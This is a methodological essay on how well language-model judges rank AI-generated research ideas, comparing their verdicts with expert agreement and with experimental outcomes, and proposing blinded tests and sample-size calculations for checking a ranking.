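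Some of that accuracy may come from memory. The papers, scores and decisions were public before GPT-5's release in August 2025, so its training data may have included the outcomes it was asked to predict. The Stanford test has the same risk, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out months after the ICLR 2024 decisions. The safest test uses papers whose reviews appeared after the judge's training cutoff.

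Hindsight is harder to remove. Researchers write up the version of the idea that worked and design the paper around their results. Turning the paper back into a proposal removes the results but may keep those choices, which are clues that a new proposal doesn't contain.

### Picking the real hypothesis out of sixteen

A judge can also pass a test with known answers by using clues unrelated to science. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) used the 1,323 papers in *ResearchBench*, each with its real hypothesis and 15 wrong alternatives. When GPT-5 read all 16 hypotheses and listed the five most plausible, it ranked the real one first for 16.6% of papers, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing.

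The researchers also tried choosing hypotheses without asking a model for a verdict. They gave an open model the background and research question, recorded how strongly it predicted each token of each hypothesis, and chose the hypothesis with the highest average. Across seven open models and two ways of computing the average, this method picked the real hypothesis 33.0% of the time. The best of the 14 combinations, which used a Llama model with only one billion parameters, reached 53.1%.

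Rajwal and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence is a better sign of scientific correctness than a prompted ranking. A simpler explanation for their result is that the real hypotheses are worded differently from the alternatives, which other models wrote. A one-billion-parameter model is unlikely to contain more scientific knowledge than GPT-5, but its confidence could easily depend on wording. Rewriting all 16 hypotheses in one style would help show which explanation is right. Until someone does that, ranking new ideas by model confidence is risky, especially since it favours predictable text.

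### From finished papers to new ideas

The Stanford judge did much worse on the ideas it was meant to rank. Si and colleagues split each idea's human reviewers into two groups and used one group's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. The other group agreed with this sorting 56.1% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairwise ranking matched the reviewers 53.3% of the time, the best result of any model they tried.

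With only 147 ideas, the difference between 53.3% and 56.1% could easily be chance. The drop from 71.4% on conference papers is more informative, but the judge is only part of the cause. On the ICLR papers, human reviewers agreed 71.9% of the time by the same measure. People find it harder to agree about an untested idea than about a finished paper, and when experts disagree with each other, a judge can't agree with all of them.

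### 105 researchers and 14 judges

*Ideation Arena* provides the largest direct comparison of model judges with experts on research proposals. In it, 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 comparisons of proposals from 24 systems (14 plain models, and five agents that each ran on two models). For each task, every system received the titles and abstracts of a real paper's references and had to propose a new method without searching for more papers. The experts saw pairs of proposals in their own fields, without the systems' names, and chose "A wins", "B wins", "Tie" or "Both Bad" on each of five criteria.

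Fourteen models then judged the same pairs. The benchmark reports *Soft Accuracy*, which gives partial credit for ties. Its published baselines for random guessing are consistent with giving a judge one point for matching the expert's answer, half a point if only one of them calls a tie, and nothing for picking the opposite winner.

| Criterion | Random guessing | Best judge | Agreement between experts |
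|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 50.6% | 72.6% | 56.8% |
| Novelty | 51.3% | 68.5% | 54.4% |
| Feasibility | 51.7% | 64.6% | 53.8% |
| Significance | 51.9% | 65.7% | 56.5% |
| Specificity | 51.1% | 69.3% | 55.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge on every criterion except specificity, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 led. Feasibility was the hardest criterion to judge, and only three of the 14 judges scored above 60% on it. Mistakes about feasibility matter to a laboratory because it can waste time on a proposal that reads well but can't work.

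A model's skill at writing proposals was a poor guide to its skill at judging them. GPT-5.1 wrote the highest-rated proposals but came ninth as a judge, with 64.3% on overall quality. Gemini 3 Pro came tenth as a writer. An agent's builder therefore has no reason to assume that the model with the best ideas should also rank them.

Small differences between judges are also unreliable. When the researchers reran 11 of the judges on 500 comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 64.6% to 69.5%.

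The same judges would probably score lower inside a tournament. The 24 systems differed greatly, with ratings from 675 to 1294. If those ratings use the usual 400-point scale, always picking the proposal from the higher-rated system, without reading either one, would score about 72% on overall quality. This estimate is slightly high because the ratings come from the same votes, but the best judge did no better. The weakest systems often wrote short overviews with no experimental plan, which are easy to spot. Differences are much harder to see when one agent writes every idea in the same format.

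### Can a judge beat the experts' own agreement?

The gap between 72.6% and 56.8% does not show that the best judge outperforms the experts, because a judge can agree with individual experts more often than they agree with one another. For example, if 70% of experts prefer A to B, two random experts agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, while a judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random expert 70% of the time.

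The gap can't be arbitrarily large, however. If experts agree with one another at a rate *r*, the best possible judge can match a single expert's verdicts at a rate between

*r* and 0.5 + √((*r* − 0.5)/2)

It reaches the upper limit when the experts split in the same proportion on every pair. It can't exceed *r* when they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

With *r* at 56.8%, a judge can score at most 68%, so the best judge's 72.6% should be impossible if the 56.8% and 72.6% figures measure the same thing. *Ideation Arena* also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for overall quality, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On the Soft Accuracy scale, that would correspond to experts agreeing about 81% of the time, and the highest possible score for a judge would then be between 81% and 89%. The best judge's score is therefore above the limit implied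 by one measure of expert agreement and well below the limit implied by the other. Comparing the score with 56.8% is not reliable evidence for or against the judge.

The method spread to other fields only in small pilots. Four biologists agreed on 53.9% of comparisons on average, and four physicists on 55.6%.

### Scientists judging hypotheses from their own field

Bao and colleagues also took scientists' ratings of AI hypotheses about puzzles from their own papers and formed 5,000 pairs, each containing two hypotheses rated by the same scientist. When model judges directly compared the two hypotheses in a pair, they agreed with the scientist on 53% to 61% of pairs, depending on the judge and the criterion. The judges' preferences also shifted when the researchers asked the same question in logically equivalent wording, so an operator should test the exact prompt that the tournament uses.

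The study compares its results with a human agreement rate of 61.0%, but that figure comes from a different task, in which conference reviewers judged submitted papers. Nobody else rated the same hypotheses, so the ceiling for this task could be higher or lower.

Training on expert preferences helped more than choosing a well-known judge. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the scientists' biology ratings agreed with them on 69% of new pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for the probability of being true. In *LigBench*, similar training on past papers raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 51.4% to 71.4%. An operator with thousands of labels could train a judge this way, but it would also learn the experts' prejudices.

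The scientists showed measurable prejudices, rating hypotheses that resembled their own work as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. They also knew that all the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their scores. A ranking that agrees with experts is therefore partly agreeing with their tastes, and experts can only predict what will happen when someone carries out a proposal.

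### Expert checks of Co-Scientist and Robin

For 11 of the 15 difficult goals in the Co-Scientist study, the experts who had written the goals ranked the outputs of four systems without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. It also scored highest on novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

The average rank of 2.36 is very weak evidence. A system placed at random would average 2.5, with a standard error of 0.34 over 11 goals, so the difference is well within the range of chance. Gottweis and colleagues describe the ratings as subjective. They also say the experts' preferences appear to match the systems' Elo ratings, but a match across four systems doesn't show that the tournament correctly ranks the ideas within one system.

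In a larger evaluation, nine cancer and blood specialists, in two groups, assessed 78 of Co-Scientist's proposals for new uses of existing drugs. Both groups gave high marks, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.745. But another oncologist had already removed the implausible proposals, and the specialists didn't compare high-ranked ideas with low-ranked ones, so we can't tell from their marks whether the tournament ranked better ideas higher.

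Ghareeb and colleagues tuned the prompt of Robin's judge to experts' choices, so a fair test of the judge would need new pairs and preferably different experts. The ceiling on its agreement with experts would probably be low, because the first experts repeated their own verdicts only 61% of the time. By the ceiling formula, which also applies to one person's repeated verdicts, even a judge with a perfect model of each expert's preferences could match at most 73% of the experts' single verdicts, and possibly only 61%. If Robin's judge matched 65% of new expert verdicts, it might be close to the best possible result.

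### How many labelled pairs to collect

To tell a judge's agreement rate *p* from the 50% expected by chance, with an 80% probability of success, an operator needs about

*n* = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5))²

labelled pairs.

| True agreement with experts | Labelled pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Planning for 60% agreement with experts is sensible, because errors in the experts' labels lower the agreement rate of even a good judge. If an expert identifies the better idea 70% of the time, the judge does so 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 60% of pairs (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25).

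Using three experts per pair makes each label more accurate but takes more work overall. Their majority would be right 78% of the time, and the judge would agree with it on 64% of pairs. The test would then need about 95 pairs, or 285 expert verdicts instead of 194. Finding out whether a judge beats chance therefore takes fewer verdicts with one expert per pair, but measuring the ceiling requires a second verdict.

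The calculation assumes 194 independent pairs, which would require 388 different ideas. A pool of 200 ideas has only 100 pairs with no idea in common, so most operators will have to reuse ideas. They should then estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole ideas, and treat 194 pairs as a minimum.

### A procedure for testing a judge against experts

1. Draw about 200 pairs at random from the whole pool. These show whether the judge can separate good ideas from bad ones.
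2. Take a second sample from the top 20. They form 190 pairs, and the final choice is among them. The pairs are closer in quality, so a good result on the random sample says little about this one.
3. Put all the ideas in one format. Remove model names, ratings, ranks and the judge's comments, and randomise the order of each pair.
4. Give the experts and the judge the same question and the same possible answers. If one side may call a tie, the other should be able to as well.
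5. Have two experts judge every pair independently, without discussing it.
6. Report, for each sample, how often the judge agrees with an expert and how often the experts agree with each other, using the same pairs and the same scoring rule.

The second sample can be much cheaper than the first. At the Stanford study's rate of $25 to review one idea, reading both ideas in 194 separate pairs would cost $9,700 per expert. An expert can read the 20 finalists once for $500 and then compare all 190 pairs. One person's tastes affect all of those verdicts, so it is better to spend the savings on more experts than on more pairs.

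Suppose the experts agree with each other on 62% of the random pairs and the judge agrees with them on 60%, while on pairs of finalists the figures are 58% and 51%. The judge is then nearly as useful as another expert for reducing a large pool, but shows no sign of being able to rank the best ideas. The operator could keep the tournament as a first filter and let scientists choose among the 20 finalists. If the experts had also agreed with each other on close to 50% of the finalist pairs, their opinions would be no better a guide than the judge's verdicts.

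## Checking the ranking against the results of carrying ideas out

Experts who approve of a proposal are predicting what will happen when someone carries it out, and they can be wrong. If an operator wants drugs that work or methods that beat existing ones, the final test of a ranking is to run the experiments and see whether the ideas near the top do better than the rest. Such experiments are expensive, so little of this evidence exists, and most of it comes from ideas that someone had already selected.

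### Forty-three ideas before and after execution

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 ideas from the earlier Stanford study, 24 written by the agent and 19 by human experts. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a randomly chosen, anonymous idea on one of them. The researchers could change details such as the data sets, but not the proposed method. Each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a four-page paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

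The table gives average scores out of ten before and after execution, and the correlation between the two across ideas.

| | Human ideas: before, after | AI ideas: before, after | Correlation: human, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 | −0.08, −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 | 0.21, −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 | 0.02, 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 | 0.16, −0.09 |

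The AI ideas lost 1.05 points on novelty, 1.76 on excitement, 1.88 on effectiveness and 1.98 overall. The human ideas lost 0.63 overall and barely changed on the other three scores. The AI ideas started ahead of the human ideas on all four scores and finished behind. Their final deficit is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, but their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure.

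Changes made during execution explain little of this. Projects in both groups had about three changes each, all to experimental details. For six AI ideas, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those six did not alter the conclusions. A better explanation is that reviewers of the proposals had often assumed the method would work, while reviewers of the papers could see when it barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or had not been compared with an obvious alternative.

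For a tournament, the correlations between early and later scores matter more than the drop. If every AI idea had lost two points, the ranking would have stayed the same. But the early scores barely predicted which ideas would score well later. A judge that closely matches expert opinion of proposals could therefore still be poor at picking the ones that succeed.

The sample is too small to prove that early scores are useless. With 24 ideas, the 95% interval for the effectiveness correlation runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, and the −0.32 correlation for excitement could easily be due to chance. Disagreement among reviewers also weakens any correlation. The study doesn't test the agent's ranker, because the ranker or the first author picked all the AI ideas from a much larger pool and nobody carried out the ideas they passed over.

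### What Co-Scientist's and Robin's laboratory tests measured

Gottweis and colleagues gave cancer specialists Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia. The specialists chose five, and three of those inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. For a second list, the system had to propose drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against the disease. Experts selected three, and one, KIRA6, inhibited leukaemia cells. In a separate project on liver scarring, experts selected three top-ranked targets, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small lab-grown liver tissues.

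These results show that Co-Scientist's pool contained good ideas. They don't show that the tournament ranked those ideas above worse ones, because nobody tested a low-ranked drug. If drugs from the bottom of the list had inhibited the cells just as often, the ranking would have added nothing. The experts who chose from the list might also have picked equally good drugs from an unranked one. The sample is small too, so three successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%.

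A success rate means little without a baseline. *When AI Does Science* (2025) checked three hypotheses from another AI scientist, KOSMOS, against simple null models of what chance would produce. For Co-Scientist, the equivalent baseline would be how often drugs drawn at random from the same candidates pass the same cell test.

Success also needs to be defined in advance. KIRA6 inhibited one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, against 180 for a non-cancerous control line, a promising gap. But two other leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control, needing 870 and 1,750 nanomolar. Gottweis and colleagues also tested seven drug combinations on two cell lines. In two of the combinations, the drugs worked better together than separately in both lines, and in six they did so in at least one. Either count could be reported as the success rate.

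Even a clear result in cells doesn't establish that a drug helps patients. Binimetinib was one of the three successes in the first set, yet an earlier clinical trial found that it did little on its own for heavily treated patients with one form of the disease. Gottweis and colleagues propose it for a different group of patients and say that cell tests can't replace clinical ones.

Robin's first experiment was closer to a test of the ranking, because Ghareeb and colleagues tested the five highest-ranked candidates. Published work had already shown that one of them, the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632, could help the relevant eye cells swallow debris. But the team did not test the other 25 candidates, so there are no results from lower-ranked candidates to compare with those from the top five.

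Ripasudil, the drug that FutureHouse presents as Robin's discovery, came from a later round. After receiving the results for Y-27632, Robin proposed new candidates, and the researchers tested ten of them. Like Y-27632, ripasudil is a ROCK inhibitor, so the first laboratory result probably deserves at least as much credit as the judge for finding it. Ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold according to Robin's analysis of the data and 1.75-fold according to a human analysis.

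One case involves the rank itself. Researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain mobile genetic elements spread among species of bacteria, a question they had answered in unpublished work. The hypothesis that its tournament ranked first, without access to the answer, matched their finding. This is an impressive result, but a single question, chosen by people who knew it had a good answer, can't give a success rate.

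### Can models predict experimental results?

A tournament could rank ideas by expected success if its judge could predict results. Since 2025, researchers have tested this ability directly, using many more outcomes than any laboratory has produced by testing a tournament's ideas.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took 1,585 pairs of methods from AI conference papers and asked models which method had won on more benchmarks. At least one method in each pair appeared after the main model's cut-off date, to keep the answers out of the training data. With a search tool that could find only earlier papers, GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9% of pairs. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, it was right on 77%.

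They also checked whether the model relied on shortcuts. Authors usually report that their own new method beats older ones, so a model could score well by picking the newer idea. The fine-tuned model's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, but the model had a slight bias toward longer descriptions.

The scoring rule makes chance performance hard to define, because a model earned credit only if it chose the winner in both presentation orders. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, while one that kept its first guess would score 50%. Wen and colleagues call the models without fine-tuning no better than random, but that follows only if those models rarely contradicted themselves. A judge that contradicts itself on 30% of pairs and scores 52% overall is right on 74% of the pairs it judges consistently. Studies should separately report how often a judge contradicts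 itself and how often it is right when it is consistent.

The smaller tests are weaker evidence. On 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, the fine-tuned system was right 29 times and the majority vote of five experts was right 22 times, a difference that could be due to chance. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, where leakage was impossible, the system was right 21 times. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each of these 33 pairs compared a new idea with its baseline, so the system's score also needs to be compared with the score from always picking the baseline.

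Training on past results may not carry over to new fields. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used the same scoring rule on pairs from public leaderboards. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters was right on 77.1% of pairs about language processing, against 61.1% for GPT-5. On 705 newer pairs from other fields, the fine-tuned model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The newer pairs were probably harder, since they included methods with nearly equal results, but the fine-tuned model also lost its entire advantage over GPT-5.

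The best evidence about current models comes from Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* Three models wrote ideas for changing working solutions to eight machine-learning competitions, and the researchers ran the changed solutions. Five models then predicted each new score from the idea, the existing code and the edit to it. This left 269 ideas with both a prediction and a result.

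Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a correlation of 0.70 between its predicted changes and the real ones. The weakest model, Kimi K3, had a correlation of 0.36. Under a simple statistical model, picking the idea that Opus ranks first would give about 70% of the gain from picking the best one. The models showed no measurable self-preference, which is encouraging for self-judged tournaments where judges predict a checkable number instead of stating a general preference.

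A judge would probably be less accurate in an idea tournament than these figures suggest. To get a wide range of outcomes, Bansal and colleagues asked for equal numbers of ideas meant to raise the score and ideas meant to lower it. Opus predicted the direction correctly 82% of the time, but by the paper's counts, someone who knew only which effect the writer intended would have been right about 74% of the time. In a real tournament every writer is trying to raise the score, so the outcomes are closer together and harder to rank.

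Scores are much lower for predictions in the natural sciences. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models about 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. They used only experiments published after March 2025, to limit the chance that the models had already seen the results. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. Many questions asked for a number or a written explanation, so these percentages aren't comparable with accuracy at choosing between two ideas. Some of the models were released months after the cut-off and may have seen a few of the papers, but that would have raised their scores.

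Experts were right about 80% of the time on outcomes they rated as predictable without doing the experiment, compared with 5% on outcomes they rated as unpredictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their confidence. An operator in these fields can therefore learn something by asking experts which results they think they can predict, but should ignore a judge's stated confidence until someone has checked it against the results of similar experiments.

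Even weak predictions can save work if they are checked against real results. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached only 61.5% accuracy when predicting which of two machine-learning solutions would perform better. Their agent used such predictions to choose which solutions to run, then ran them to check, and converged six times faster than agents that relied on running everything.

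### Testing top-ranked ideas against random ones

A direct test of a ranking needs results for ideas that the ranking didn't favour.

1. Remove duplicates and any ideas that the laboratory can't safely or affordably test, before anyone there sees the ranks.
2. Take the ten top-ranked ideas that remain, and draw ten more at random from the others.
3. Have someone outside the laboratory put all 20 in one format, remove ranks and the judge's comments, and keep the key. Assign the ideas to staff at random.
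4. Write down what will count as success, including the materials, dose, control, method of analysis and threshold. Decide how to count projects that nobody finishes.
5. Carry out and analyse all 20 before opening the key.

The agent can help with the fourth step. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang and colleagues required every proposal to name one decisive measurement and the result that would refute its hypothesis. The same requirement would give a laboratory a draft criterion for each idea, though their benchmark doesn't measure whether the ideas succeed. The rule for unfinished projects also matters. In the Stanford execution study, 23 of the 66 people who joined didn't finish, mostly for personal reasons.

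Comparing the top-ranked ideas with random ones is more useful than comparing them with the lowest-ranked, because the operator needs to know whether choosing by rank works better than choosing without the ranking. A gap between the top and the bottom might show only that the judge can recognise terrible ideas.

If experts will make the final choice, as in the Co-Scientist project, the test should include them. The operator can mix the 30 top-ranked drugs with 30 random ones, hide each drug's rank and group, and have the experts choose five from each group. Any difference in success then comes from the tournament, because the experts had the same chance to improve both groups.

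### How little 20 ideas can prove

Suppose five of the ten top-ranked ideas succeed and two of the ten random ones do. The difference between 50% and 20% would be only weak evidence that the ranking works. If the ranking were worthless and the seven successes fell among the 20 ideas by chance, the top group would get five or more of them 17% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +70 percentage points. With two successes in the random group, the top group would need eight to pass the usual test for significance.

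The test will also usually miss a real advantage. If the true success rates are 50% and 20%, an experiment with ten ideas in each group will show a significant difference only about 13% of the time. A negative result would therefore be almost no evidence against the ranking.

| Success rate of top-ranked ideas | Success rate of random ideas | Ideas needed in each group to find the difference 80% of the time |
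|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40 |
| 40% | 20% | 80 |
| 30% | 20% | 290 |

At the rates Si and colleagues paid, executing and reviewing one idea costs about $2,900, excluding compute. Twenty ideas would cost around $57,000, and the 80 ideas in the first row around $230,000.

Measuring how well each idea works, instead of only whether it passes, gives more information for the same budget. Suppose the pool has 200 ideas, and the ten top-ranked ones are tested against ten random ones. If the ratings had a correlation of 0.3 with the measured results, the ranking would be modestly useful, but the test would detect a difference between the two groups only about a quarter of the time. If the correlation were 0.7, as it was for Opus on machine-learning ideas, the test would detect a difference more than 90% of the time.

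A laboratory can also collect the evidence gradually. If it tests five ideas per round, it could give one place to a random idea, hide the ranks from the people doing the tests, and pool the results across rounds. If top-ranked ideas succeed 50% of the time and random ones 20%, about 25 rounds would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each round would test one fewer top-ranked idea, which is a small loss if the ranking is poor. The rounds can be combined only if the judge, the prompt and the definition of success stay the same.

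### Cheaper sources of results

Small computational experiments are the most practical substitute because an operator can run one for every idea in the pool, including the lowest-ranked. Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns written ideas about training language models into code and runs the resulting experiments in parallel. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that such a program could execute over 90% of the ideas from two Claude models on one of these training problems.

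With results for 200 ideas, an operator can correlate the ratings with the outcomes. An observed correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.42, much narrower than the interval from 20 expensive projects. Carrying out every idea also shows whether the judge can order the best ideas or only filter out the weak ones.

Automated runs add their own errors. Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, and 58 gave nearly the same result with both models. Some of the others differed because the idea left choices open, or because one program stopped early and submitted a trivial answer. It makes sense to repeat surprising results and to run the finalists several times with different random seeds. Success should depend on a fixed measure. The developers of *NeuriCo*, an open-source research agent, concluded from 180 runs on more than 60 machine-learning ideas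 that agents execute experiments well but can't judge the quality of research.

The main weakness of this substitute is that it tests the judge on a different kind of idea. Ranking 15-minute changes to a program well is weak evidence that the judge can rank drugs for an eye disease. It is better evidence when the tournament's ideas are about machine learning, though even then a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

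For laboratory sciences, unpublished results are a closer match. Many groups have records of experiments they carried out but never published, often because the experiments failed. These records are unlikely to be in a model's training data, and they include the negative results that journals tend to leave out. The operator can enter the original proposals in a tournament and compare the ranking with the experiments' results. The proposals must have been written before the experiments, so that hindsight doesn't affect them.

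Forty old projects would still give only a rough estimate, since an observed correlation of 0.3 would have a confidence interval from about 0 to 0.56. The group also chose those projects because they seemed promising, so the sample leaves out most of the weak ideas that a tournament has to reject. Adding results from several laboratories would narrow the interval, but only drawing ideas at random from the agent's own pool would correct the selection bias.
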